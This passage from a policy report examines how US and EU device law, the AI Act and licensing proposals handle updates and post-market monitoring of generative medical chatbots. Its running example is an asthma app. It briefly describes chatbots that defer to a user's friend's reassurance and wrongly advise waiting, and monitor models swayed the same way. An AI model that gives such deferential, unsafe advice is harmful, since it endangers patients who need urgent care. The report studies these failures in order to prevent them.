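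Plans of this kind fit language models badly because, as Hall Render points out, generative systems can change in ways that are hard to specify beforehand. The asthma company can name the next model but can't describe how it will differ from the old one, so the testing protocol has to provide almost all the protection. The tests may be enough to keep a dangerous update from reaching patients, but they can detect only the kinds of failure the company thought to test for, and a completely new model may fail in ways the old one never did.

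The FDA would have better reason to accept such a plan for a product that limits what the model does. UpDoc's plan, for example, requires its dosing logic to stay deterministic. If an asthma app used its model only to record facts and left the advice to a fixed rule, the company could test a replacement model by checking its records against the correct ones. If the model itself gives the advice, much more could go wrong.

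### Approval in Europe

Under the MDR, the procedure for changes depends on the risk class. The manufacturer of a class III device needs its notified body's approval for a change that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use (Annex IX, section 4.10). For most class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body mainly supervises the quality system and examines a sample of the technical files. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any substantial changes it plans to make to the quality system or to the range of devices the system covers.

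The uncertainty over whether the asthma app is class III or class IIb therefore also matters after sale. In class III, the notified body would have to approve a new model before patients used it. In class IIb, the manufacturer might treat the replacement as routine work under procedures the notified body had already audited. Unless the manufacturer's contract with the notified body required earlier notice, the notified body might first learn of the new model at its next audit.

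The MDR also requires a new device identifier when a modification changes the software's original performance, its safety or the way it interprets data (Annex VI). A manufacturer that doesn't know its model has changed will keep the old identifier. Anyone who later investigates why two patients received conflicting advice would then believe that both had used the same product.

The current MDR has no express provision for a plan like the American PCCP. In its December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR, the European Commission acknowledged that certification lacks predictable timelines and that practices differ across the EU, both of which make frequent updates harder. The proposal is still under negotiation, so it isn't settled whether the revised MDR will let manufacturers get changes approved in advance.

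The AI Act does make allowance for planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that meets two conditions:

- The provider (roughly, the manufacturer) didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed.

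Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after sale, covering changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in its technical documentation. Most chatbots don't continue to learn, so the asthma company would do better to rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes planned changes to any system. A regulator would presumably expect the plan to include tests and limits, since otherwise a company could exempt every future update just by stating that it planned to make updates.

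The Commission's device proposal could remove most of these duties before they start in August 2028. Manufacturers could then also lose the exception for planned changes, unless the revised MDR contains its own.

### When the model's developer makes the change

These rules work best when the manufacturer decides to make a change. If the manufacturer builds on another company's foundation model, that company may make that decision instead. In 2024, the FDA told its advisers that generative products may depend on models that their developers intend to change "rapidly and often".

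A typical app sends each message to the model developer's computers through a programming interface, and the app's code names the model that should answer. Some of these names always refer to one fixed version, but the developer can switch others to a new model overnight. The person with asthma could then get different advice on Friday from what they would have got on Thursday, even though the app's own code had not changed.

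Quality-system rules may not prompt anyone to recheck a device when its behaviour changes. Under the US regulation, manufacturers verify a released device after a design change, but Lenz notes that the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct modification. If the developer updates the model without announcing it, the manufacturer has no design change of its own to verify.

The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper but did not settle it. Innolitics reports that Question 22 covers which changes a manufacturer could handle within its own quality system, and that Question 24 covers changes that a foundation model's developer initiates. The agency also asks which contracts and technical controls would help manufacturers detect and respond to those changes. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering options ranging from keeping a record in the manufacturer's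 files to getting FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

The FDA would struggle to require authorisation before a developer updates its model. It can forbid the asthma company from selling an app with an unreviewed model. But if the model isn't itself a device, the agency probably can't make the model's developer keep the old version running. If the developer retired that version, the asthma company might have to withdraw the app until the FDA had reviewed the new one.

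### A confidential file for the FDA

The FDA is also considering a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send the agency confidential information, and manufacturers could refer to it in their own submissions with the developer's permission. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to an arrangement for medicines. A gel capsule maker may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA still needs to know what they are.

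A file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its results on health-related tests. It could also include the developer's commitments about updates and whether it keeps audit logs. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

Innolitics reports that the FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical device companies are probably a small part of a large developer's business, and the developer would have to hand over valuable secrets to help them. It might also worry that the file would make its own model look like a device, since listing the health care uses it supports could count as evidence of intended use. The FDA could reduce this worry by promising not to use the files as such evidence.

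Innolitics is more hopeful, and thinks developers might use such disclosures to stand out from competitors. That could work if enough hospitals and device companies chose models for this reason, but a developer with plenty of other customers could still decline to disclose.

Even with a complete file on one version of a model, the FDA would know little about how the next version will answer a breathless person. A developer's commitment to give notice of changes helps only if the developer keeps it. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

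### Pinning, notice and repeated tests

A manufacturer can partly protect itself through version pinning, in which its app always calls one dated version of the model and the developer agrees not to change that version. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate now for pinning and notice of changes. Pinning prevents unannounced updates, but only until the developer retires the old version.

Suppose the developer gives six months' notice before retiring the model. If the asthma company needs three months to test the replacement and the FDA takes 90 days to review it, the company has no time left to fix any problems the tests reveal. If a PCCP covered the replacement, the company could use those 90 days for more testing.

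Pinning an app to one version of a model can also preserve a fault. CTA, a trade association for the technology industry, warned the FDA that rules designed for physical devices could undermine "rapid safety updates" to generative AI. If a developer fixes its model's tendency to agree with friends who reassure the user, an app that stays on the old version keeps the fault. This is a good argument for quick reviews, but it does little to justify skipping the tests, because an update that makes a model safer on average may still make its advice on asthma worse.

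A manufacturer could get firmer control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The model's developer then couldn't change the copy the app uses, but the manufacturer would have to maintain and secure the system itself.

Hall Render recommends that companies review their contracts for update notices, audit rights and contingency plans. A manufacturer that receives an update notice knows when to test, but not how the update has affected the advice. A start-up may also lack the bargaining power to get update notices from a large developer.

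Repeating the tests from before sale can reveal an unannounced update. According to WSGR, the FDA is considering repeat tests on a fixed schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the agency whether a nightly performance test would be enough to catch an unannounced change. Nightly tests limit how long a fault can go unnoticed, but if the model changed on Friday afternoon and the person with asthma asked for advice that evening, the next test would come too late to help them.

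### How far answers move between versions

A new model version can change a product's behaviour even if the manufacturer's own instructions stay the same. Sharma and colleagues found that medical disclaimers disappeared between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5, so a manufacturer that relied on the model to supply this warning could have lost it by switching versions.

A model's accuracy can also stay almost the same while many of its answers change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) when they gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 the same questions from American medical licensing exams. Both versions are long obsolete, but after any update, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

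Xiao and colleagues' retest of public chatbots is more recent, but it couldn't separate the effects of chance from those of any updates between the two rounds. A manufacturer with a pinned copy of the old version can do this by running it several times to see how much the answers vary by chance, then running the new version and looking for any additional change.

### Forty better and forty worse

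Suppose the asthma company has 1,000 test messages. The app gives the right advice on 900 of them before the developer updates the model, and on 900 afterwards, but they aren't the same 900:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 90% both times. McNemar's test, a standard way of comparing two sets of results on the same cases, wouldn't detect a difference either. It uses only the messages whose result changed. If *b* is the number that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right, then

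χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 40)² / 80 = 0

Now suppose that in 30 of the 40 new errors, people describe an emergency in everyday words, such as "can't catch my breath", and the app tells them to wait. The 40 improvements are all cases of minor illness that the old version had sent to hospital. The app now sends fewer people to hospital unnecessarily, but it is more dangerous.

The problem becomes obvious if the company looks at the emergencies separately. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 messages describe emergencies in everyday words, and the app used to get 92 of them right but now gets 62. Undertriage in this group has risen from 8% to 38%. If each changed result had been equally likely to be better or worse, the chance of all 30 being worse would be (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. The evidence is weaker if many of the messages are versions of the same few cases, but the company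 would still have good reason to stop the update.

Whether the law would catch this update depends on the product's legal status and on what the manufacturer knows:

| Rule | Would it catch the update? |
|---|---|
| American test for a new 510(k) | Yes, if the manufacturer learns of the update and recognises that it could affect safety |
| PCCP | No, if the plan requires only 90% accuracy overall. Yes, if it limits missed emergencies in everyday words |
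| MDR, class III | Probably, if the manufacturer reports the update and the notified body asks for results by type of case |
| MDR, class IIa or IIb | Perhaps not until a later audit |
| AI Act, from August 2028 | Yes, if the update was unplanned, the app no longer meets the accuracy or robustness requirements and the provider knows it |
| Device law, for a general chatbot that isn't a device | No |

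Of these rules, a PCCP offers the best chance of stopping the update before it reaches patients, because the company would have to agree the tests and limits with the FDA beforehand. The company could run each emergency message ten times on both versions and reject the update if the failure rate rose by more than chance would explain. A limit of zero new errors would block almost every update, since even an unchanged model gets some messages right on one run and wrong on the next.

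## Does monitoring after sale detect failures that depend on wording?

Even good release tests will miss some faults, and regulators rely on post-market monitoring to find them. Much of that monitoring begins when someone notices a fault. The owner of a faulty glucose meter may notice when a second meter gives a different reading, but a chatbot user normally sees only one answer. A person with asthma who mentions a friend's opinion might be told "you can wait until Monday", when the same message without that opinion would have brought "be seen tonight". Because they don't know this, they have no reason to suspect or report a fault.

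### What an American manufacturer must report

An American device manufacturer has 30 days to send the FDA an adverse event report, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. The clock starts when the manufacturer learns, from any source, of information that reasonably suggests that its device:

- may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury; or
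- has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again.

A manufacturer must report within five days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report some events, but patients don't have to.

Suppose the person with asthma follows the app's advice and ends up in intensive care. The doctors there may never hear about the app, in which case the hospital has nothing to report. If the person later complains to the company, the company has to report the event and investigate its cause.

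A malfunction can be reportable without injuring anyone, so the "Monday" reply could qualify even if the person recovered. But someone has to notice it. Under the FDA's instructions for the report form, a manufacturer becomes aware on the day any employee acquires the information. A conversation probably doesn't start the reporting period while it sits unread on a server, but it may once an employee reads it. This gives a company some reason not to read many conversations.

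It is also unclear when a wrong answer is a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may have been sound, since one in five patients given that prediction should be healthy. Only results from many patients could show that the device is miscalibrated. Similarly, if the asthma app is labelled as giving the right advice 98% of the time, the company might treat one wrong "Monday" as part of the expected 2%.

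### The prompt has no box on the form

The form dates from a time when devices were mostly physical objects. The Code of Federal Regulations section *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the form's required contents, including the lot number, the expiry date, any implantation date and whether the user returned the device for evaluation. Nothing on the list is specific to a prompt, a conversation or the version of an AI model.

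Someone investigating the asthma case would need all of these:

| What the investigator needs | Where it could go on the form |
|---|---|
| The user's exact words | The general description of the event |
| The earlier messages and replies | The same description, or an attachment |
| The foundation model's version | The narrative, since the device identifiers describe the product as a whole |
| The system prompt and temperature | The narrative, unless the company considers them proprietary |
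| The advice given to the same facts in other words | The manufacturer's summary of its own evaluation |

The description could hold most of this, but the FDA tells people filing reports not to include personal or proprietary information in it. A user's message may be full of personal details, and a company may regard its system prompt as a trade secret. The person filing the report might therefore write only "patient with asthma received incorrect advice", leaving out the friend.

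*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, an October 2026 article on AI-generated dietary advice, recommends keeping fuller records that contain the model version, system instructions, complete prompts, conversation history, sampling settings and retrieval sources. These would be enough to rerun the asthma conversation if the old model were still available. But a company using someone else's model may not know exactly which version replied. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that some vendors don't disclose a detailed version identifier, and advises researchers to keep transcripts where possible.

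Reporters also choose standard codes for the problem, and the FDA tells them to pick the most detailed code that fits. They used "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" 156,996 times in reports received from April to August 2026, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. The "Monday" reply would probably get the same code as faulty glucose readings. Reporters used another code, which means that no appropriate term was available, 15,295 times in the same period.

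The duty to investigate may be more useful than the form. The manufacturer must report what it can learn by testing the device, so a careful company could rerun the conversation without the friend's remark and compare the advice. One complaint could then reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. But a less careful company might run the original message once, get the answer "tonight" by chance and close the case.

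### What the reports on AI devices contain

The FDA has published device reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices that had gone through the 510(k) route. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, with 319 for a system that identifies microbes and 275 for a blood glucose monitor. These products aren't necessarily worse than the others, because the database doesn't show how often people used each device, and their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting.

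The reports were often incomplete. None gave the location of the event. About 32% had no event date, compared with 22% for devices in general, and 30% didn't give the reporter's occupation, compared with 13%. For a chatbot, a missing date would mean that an investigator couldn't work out which version of the model had replied.

Even complete entries could mislead, and the number of reports is a poor guide to danger. Both reports that recorded a death concerned the glucose monitor, but the people who filed them did not indicate that the device was responsible. Another report recorded an injury after a heart test missed a problem, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended people.

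The study also identifies a property that comes close to the problem of wording, which it calls algorithmic stability. Patients who are alike in medically relevant ways should get similar outputs. One way to write this is

*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)) ≤ *K* × *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* and *x′* are the facts about two patients, *f* is the device's output, *d* is the distance between two things, and *K* is a fixed limit. The three asthma messages contain the same clinical facts, so the distance between them is zero. The advice on urgency should therefore be identical, whatever the value of *K*.

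An adverse event report covers a single case, but instability shows only when at least two cases are compared. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly performance updates, compare pairs of similar patients and deliberately search for weaknesses. The American Hospital Association has also asked the FDA to adapt adverse event reporting to problems such as algorithmic instability, according to the trade magazine 24x7. For chatbots, the paired comparisons should include the same patient described in different words.

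According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, nobody can determine how common an event is, or what caused it, from these reports alone, because of under-reporting, inaccuracies and the lack of data on use. The problem may be getting worse. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a study which found that the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that this had left at least 12,000 adverse events out of the count.

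The FDA is replacing its old databases with a single system. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters* gave May 2026 as the scheduled date for replacing MAUDE. The new system should make reports easier to search, but the user's prompt will still be missing if nobody recorded it.

### Recalls come early, and often without warning

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

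The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. The study was observational, so it can't show that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. They searched for warning signs in MAUDE and in safety notices on European regulators' websites, and found none in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some records.

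The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% where this information was missing. After adjustment for other factors, the estimate for missing information was much less certain (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). Problems with how people used a device had a stronger association with recall, but that interval was also wide (0.97 to 10.71).

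Manufacturers could wrongly classify chatbot failures as "usage" problems. If a user mentions a friend and gets bad advice, the manufacturer might record that the user asked in an unexpected way, even though the app responded badly to an ordinary remark.

These studies mostly cover products such as image-analysis software, so their rates don't carry over to chatbots. Recall data could also miss many chatbot faults, because Lee and colleagues excluded software updates not labelled as recalls, and a chatbot company can often change a system prompt overnight.

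### European duties cover trends as well as incidents

Under the MDR, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities. They have 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health. An incident also counts as serious if it might have led to such harm, so the "Monday" reply could count even if the person with asthma recovered.

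Two other duties suit software better than individual reports do. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that aren't serious, if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. They must also write periodic safety reports for devices in class IIa and above, at least every year for classes IIb and III. These reports include estimates of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often, which can supply the denominator that MAUDE lacks.

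Trend reporting can still miss failures that depend on wording. If the asthma app has always given worse advice to people who mention a friend, its failure rate may never increase. To detect the problem, the manufacturer would have to compare results between wordings as well as from month to month.

The EU is building a shared device database, EUDAMED. Four of its six modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, but the vigilance module, which covers incident reports and safety notices, was not one of them. Ren and colleagues had to use a tool that collected safety notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A fault that produced two reports in each of ten countries could look minor to every authority.

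The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data actively throughout a system's life. Device manufacturers can build this into their MDR monitoring. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs would help an investigator, although the Act doesn't expressly require them to include the full text of every conversation. Incidents in which a device harms someone's health would still mainly be reported under the MDR.

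These duties won't apply to AI devices until August 2028, and the Commission's separate device proposal could limit them before then. They also leave manufacturers to decide what to measure. According to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, neither the AI Act nor device law specifies measures of drift suited to free-text output. The article suggests that each deployment keep a reference set of test cases and score the model on it regularly.

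### Most conversations fall outside all of this

Adverse event duties apply to devices, so the developer of a general chatbot that isn't one has no duty under device law to report the "Monday" reply, investigate it or keep a record of it, even if the user complains. The user could still report it to the FDA, but the agency would have no device manufacturer to pursue.

The evidence has a large gap because it does not show how often a worried remark changes the advice people get in real use. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, but that figure does not measure how many received bad advice. The experiments with ChatGPT Health used invented patients, and Bean and colleagues studied conversations with real people who were acting out scenarios.

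*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* proposes that companies give users, carers and clinicians an easy way to report dangerous answers, and regularly publish reports on adverse events and model updates. Companies would respond in proportion to the problem, by ending one conversation, switching off a feature or suspending the whole application. Locked-out users would still need access to crisis services.

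Hospitals are a more promising place to start, because staff can compare a product's advice with what happened to the patient. In November 2026, ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, announced that it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, told buyers to work out how they would notice a failing device and who would have the authority to switch it off. Such a programme wouldn't reach someone using an app at home unless they later came to a participating hospital and mentioned the app.

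### Three ways to look for failures

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, events that should trigger a new assessment, and how people interact with the software. The request included generative AI but proposed no new requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reported that the FDA was particularly interested in detecting changes in inputs and outputs.

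The August 2026 discussion paper turned these broad questions into three options, which Innolitics describes. Each would find some failures in the asthma app and miss others:

| Option | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the benchmarks from before sale | An update that worsens advice on the test messages | Any wording that the tests never included |
| Have independent clinicians review sampled conversations | Bad advice in wording that nobody anticipated | A fault limited to a small share of users |
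| Monitor inputs and outputs for drift | A sudden rise in slang, or a fall in advice to go to hospital | A fault that has been there since launch |

Drift monitoring can miss wording sensitivity, because an app can be sensitive to wording without its behaviour changing over time. The app might treat the friend's remark in exactly the same way every day for a year. A chart of its overall advice would then be flat and would not show the problem.

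Only reviewing sampled conversations could find failures caused by wording nobody anticipated without waiting for a complaint. Whether it does depends on how the company chooses the sample.

### A million urgent conversations

Suppose the asthma app handles a million urgent conversations in a year. In 2% of them, the user mentions a friend's reassurance, and the app wrongly advises waiting in 30% of those cases. It makes the same mistake in 1% of the rest:

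| | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the friend's remark | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Without it | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.58% | 15,800 |

The remark appears in one conversation in 50 but accounts for 38% of the failures. If the company believes the failure rate is 1%, it will expect 10 failures in a random review of 1,000 conversations, but it will find about 16 on average.

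The company could easily dismiss that difference as chance. Even if the rate were 1%, about one review in twenty would find 16 or more failures. If the company investigated only when it found at least 16, it would miss this problem about half the time.

The sample already contains evidence of the problem, though. About 20 of the 1,000 conversations include the remark, and about six of those are failures. If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of six or more failures in 20 conversations would be less than one in ten million. A reviewer could see the problem by sorting the results by wording, but not by recording only whether each answer was right or wrong.

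The company could detect more failures by searching its logs for remarks of this kind. If it reviewed 1,000 conversations that contain one, it would find about 300 failures, compared with 10 at the normal rate. Even 20 such conversations would almost certainly include at least one failure.

This works only if someone thinks to search for mentions of friends. The company could also group conversations by other features, such as slang, doubt, emphasis or questions that reveal the answer the user hopes for. It could also take 1,000 real conversations without the remark, add such a remark to each and run both versions several times. If the remark causes the failures, the altered versions would show about 300 failures. Babic and colleagues recommend comparing similar patients, and this test applies that method to real messages. A clinician would need to check that the alterations hadn't changed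 the medical facts.

The FDA has asked whether software could do some of the monitoring. A second language model could read all million conversations, which would be impractical for a team of clinicians. But the reassuring remark that swayed the app might also sway the second model. The company could reduce this risk by removing the remark before the second model assesses the case, and by having clinicians check some of the conversations that the model passes as well as those it flags.

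These figures hold only if the reviewer can recognise an urgent case. In real logs, the person with asthma may have written only "bit wheezy, mate says it's nothing, ok till Monday?" The reviewer can't tell from that message that the person needs their inhaler every three hours. To find such failures, the company would have to ask users what happened next, and those who became seriously ill might be the least likely to reply.

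### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money, strongly supports the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can continue as the model and its users change.

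There is also a good statistical argument for monitoring after sale. Real conversations would show how many users mention a friend or ask about Monday, and would include rare phrases that no affordable trial could cover. Patients may also miss out on benefits while a useful product waits for approval. The Paragon Institute (2025), a think tank that favours targeted monitoring of unpredictable AI devices, warns against delaying life-saving products and imposing costs where varying outputs do no harm.

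The argument against relying on monitoring after sale is that patients would bear the risk while the company learns. If the conversations in the example arrive evenly through the year and the company takes three months to find and fix the fault, 1,500 people who mentioned a friend will have been told to wait when they needed urgent care. The company could have caught the fault before launch with 100 test messages containing the remark, since about 30 would have received the wrong advice.

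The record of existing devices gives little confidence in monitoring after sale. Reports are often incomplete, and warning signs were missing for about half of the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied. In Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The evidence before sale is also thin. The title of an August 2026 article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, summarises how rarely anyone has tested whether these products help patients.

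The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of monitoring. Innolitics means automatic tests and regular reviews, which would be far better than waiting for complaints to reach MAUDE. But the FDA would have to make companies carry them out. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this with a time-limited clearance that lapses unless the company supplies confirming evidence. A company that promised to monitor its app but didn't would then lose permission to sell it.

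Relying on monitoring after sale seems reasonable for questions that only real use can answer, such as how common a phrase is or how people respond to the advice. It makes little sense for hazards that researchers have already found. Testing how the AI responds when a user mentions a friend's reassurance costs almost nothing before sale, and missing a failure afterwards could kill someone. The company should also agree in advance on the failure rate at which it will withdraw a feature, because it will be under pressure to keep a popular product running.

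### Who reads the conversations?

Finding these failures requires reading what people wrote when they were ill. Someone asking about asthma may also mention their job, their marriage or another person's illness. Crowell & Moring advise hospitals and their partners to check that patients' consent forms cover later uses of their data, including device monitoring. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers hospitals and their contractors, but generally not companies that sell apps directly to consumers. State privacy laws may apply to those companies instead. European data protection law gives health data special protection, with an exception that can cover the safety of medical devices.

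Privacy measures can also destroy evidence of these failures. To protect users, a company might keep only a summary, such as "adult with asthma, short of breath for two days, advised to wait". The summary leaves out the friend and the question about Monday, so nobody could discover that either had changed the advice. It would be better to remove names and other identifying details but keep the rest of the text, limit who can read it and delete it after a set period. Some people would still be recognisable from what they wrote, so the company should tell users about the reviews and keep no more conversations than it needs.

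The manufacturer has to organise this work because it has the conversations and the legal duty. It also benefits from finding few problems, which supports the FDA's suggestion that the reviewing clinicians be independent. These clinicians would need to see a random sample of conversations as well as the failures the company found by searching, and have the power to ask for more. If the app runs on another company's model, the manufacturer should record the model version with every reply, since the developer may change the model.

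With a general chatbot, the developer may have the "Monday" reply stored on its servers, along with the friend's remark that caused it. The developer could search for similar replies immediately, but device law doesn't require anyone to review the record.

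## What would other rules add for general models that are not medical devices?

Device law can also leave general chatbots unreviewed before launch. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a chatbot offering mental health support can reach millions of people even though nobody has shown that it is safe or accurate. Some existing laws already apply to these products, and doctors and lawyers have proposed others. Most of these rules depend on factors such as the task the AI performs, the power of the model, a misleading claim or an injury, rather than on a declared medical purpose.

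### Licensing AI like a doctor

The most detailed proposals would license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, point out that most of the AI tools the FDA has cleared do narrow, well-defined tasks, while people already use language models to support diagnosis and treatment in general. According to Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues think general models used in practice probably meet the definition of a device but remain largely unregulated. The American rules on intended use do not clearly support that view for a chatbot sold without health claims.

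Patel and Blumenthal also argued for regulation modelled on clinicians in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. Eglovitch reported that the FDA's discussion paper cites two recent studies of this kind, which found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules to evaluate effectively.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, April 2026) are mainly concerned with AI that works without supervision. Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports that they define autonomous clinical AI as agents that decide on care independently, with no clinician reviewing each case. They want a different framework because the technology adapts and many clinical decisions are risky.

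Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues reached a similar view of AI agents in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, but would begin by adjusting device law. *Researchers present regulatory solutions for safe implementation of AI in medicine*, from the team's own institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, describes a growing mismatch between agents and device rules in the United States and Europe. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents* reports that regulators could, in the short term, extend enforcement discretion or class some medical systems as non-devices. Later they could add voluntary routes to market that rely on data from real use, and eventually qualify agents as they do health professionals. Unless the later steps followed quickly, the short-term steps would leave the person with asthma with less protection than device law offers now.

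Two of the proposals are detailed enough to compare. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed Bergman and Bressman and also published a summary of the Bressman proposal.

| | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Bressman, Shachar and Stern |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | A score at or above the human median on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams | National board exams written for AI |
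| Supervised practice | A set number of patients in the clinic where the AI will work, with clinicians reviewing cases | A pilot at designated health systems |
| Renewal | Every one or two years, with monitoring in between | Periodic retesting |
| Who is in charge | A new federal office, funded by developers' fees | State medical boards for discipline, with a federal body to coordinate |

In Bergman's example, a rural clinic has lost most of its doctors. The AI there might get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician, and it would hand serious cases to a human.

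### Does a model's competence carry over?

A licensing exam, like the FDA's competency tests, would reveal less about a model than about a doctor, because a model that answers a case correctly in one wording may get it wrong in another. *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a Medscape article, acknowledges that a model can also excel at one test and fail badly at another.

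Supervised practice is closer to real use but may involve too few patients to reveal rare failures. Suppose clinicians review 2,000 of the AI's cases. If 1% are dangerous asthma attacks and one in ten of those patients mentions a friend's reassurance, the reviewers will see that combination about twice. If the AI wrongly advises waiting in 30% of such cases, there is a 49% chance (0.7²) that the reviewers see no failure in those two cases.

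Renewing a licence every year or two suits doctors because their knowledge changes slowly. A generative model can change daily, as Stanford Medicine notes, and could be replaced overnight by a different model with the same name. A licensed model's blind spot would also be present in every clinic that used it, whereas a doctor's affects only that doctor's patients.

Licensing could still help, mainly by applying to an AI because of what it does rather than what its maker says it is for. Examiners could also write ten versions of each case, and the licence could lapse when the model changes. But those additions come from device-style testing and change control, and the FDA's competency tests already borrow from medical training.

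### Which chatbots would need a licence?

Telling a user "You can wait until Monday" is arguably a decision about care that no clinician reviews, so it seems to fit Bergman's definition. But he describes the licensed product as "less like a chatbot and more like a medical visit", and gives much of the responsibility to the institution that deploys it. Someone using a general chatbot at home has no such institution. To protect them, the law would have to forbid unlicensed chatbots from giving this kind of advice, and developers would then need a licence or a reliable way to make their chatbots refuse. That could hurt users too, since 67 million American adults turn to general AI tools for health questions, according to an opinion piece in Newsday.

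The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a model bill for state legislatures from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators. It covers services "reasonably used" for clinical functions as well as those with a stated clinical purpose, so a general chatbot could be covered because of how people use it. The bill distinguishes "informational AI", which doesn't suggest a specific clinical action, from "advisory AI", which uses a patient's data to offer options or suggestions, including directly to the patient. An answer about whether a particular patient's asthma can wait would probably be advisory.

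The other bill comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The August version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and would give patients a right to know when an AI is treating them. The September version would allow fully autonomous AI to diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe. A physician's commentary, Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), explains the procedure:

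- The company first receives a provisional licence for two years.
- It graduates if the AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".
- If the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company gets the provisional licence automatically on its own sworn statement.

The last rule makes the bill a poor remedy for wording sensitivity. A state agency with few AI specialists could easily miss the deadline, and then the friend's remark would first be tested on patients. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

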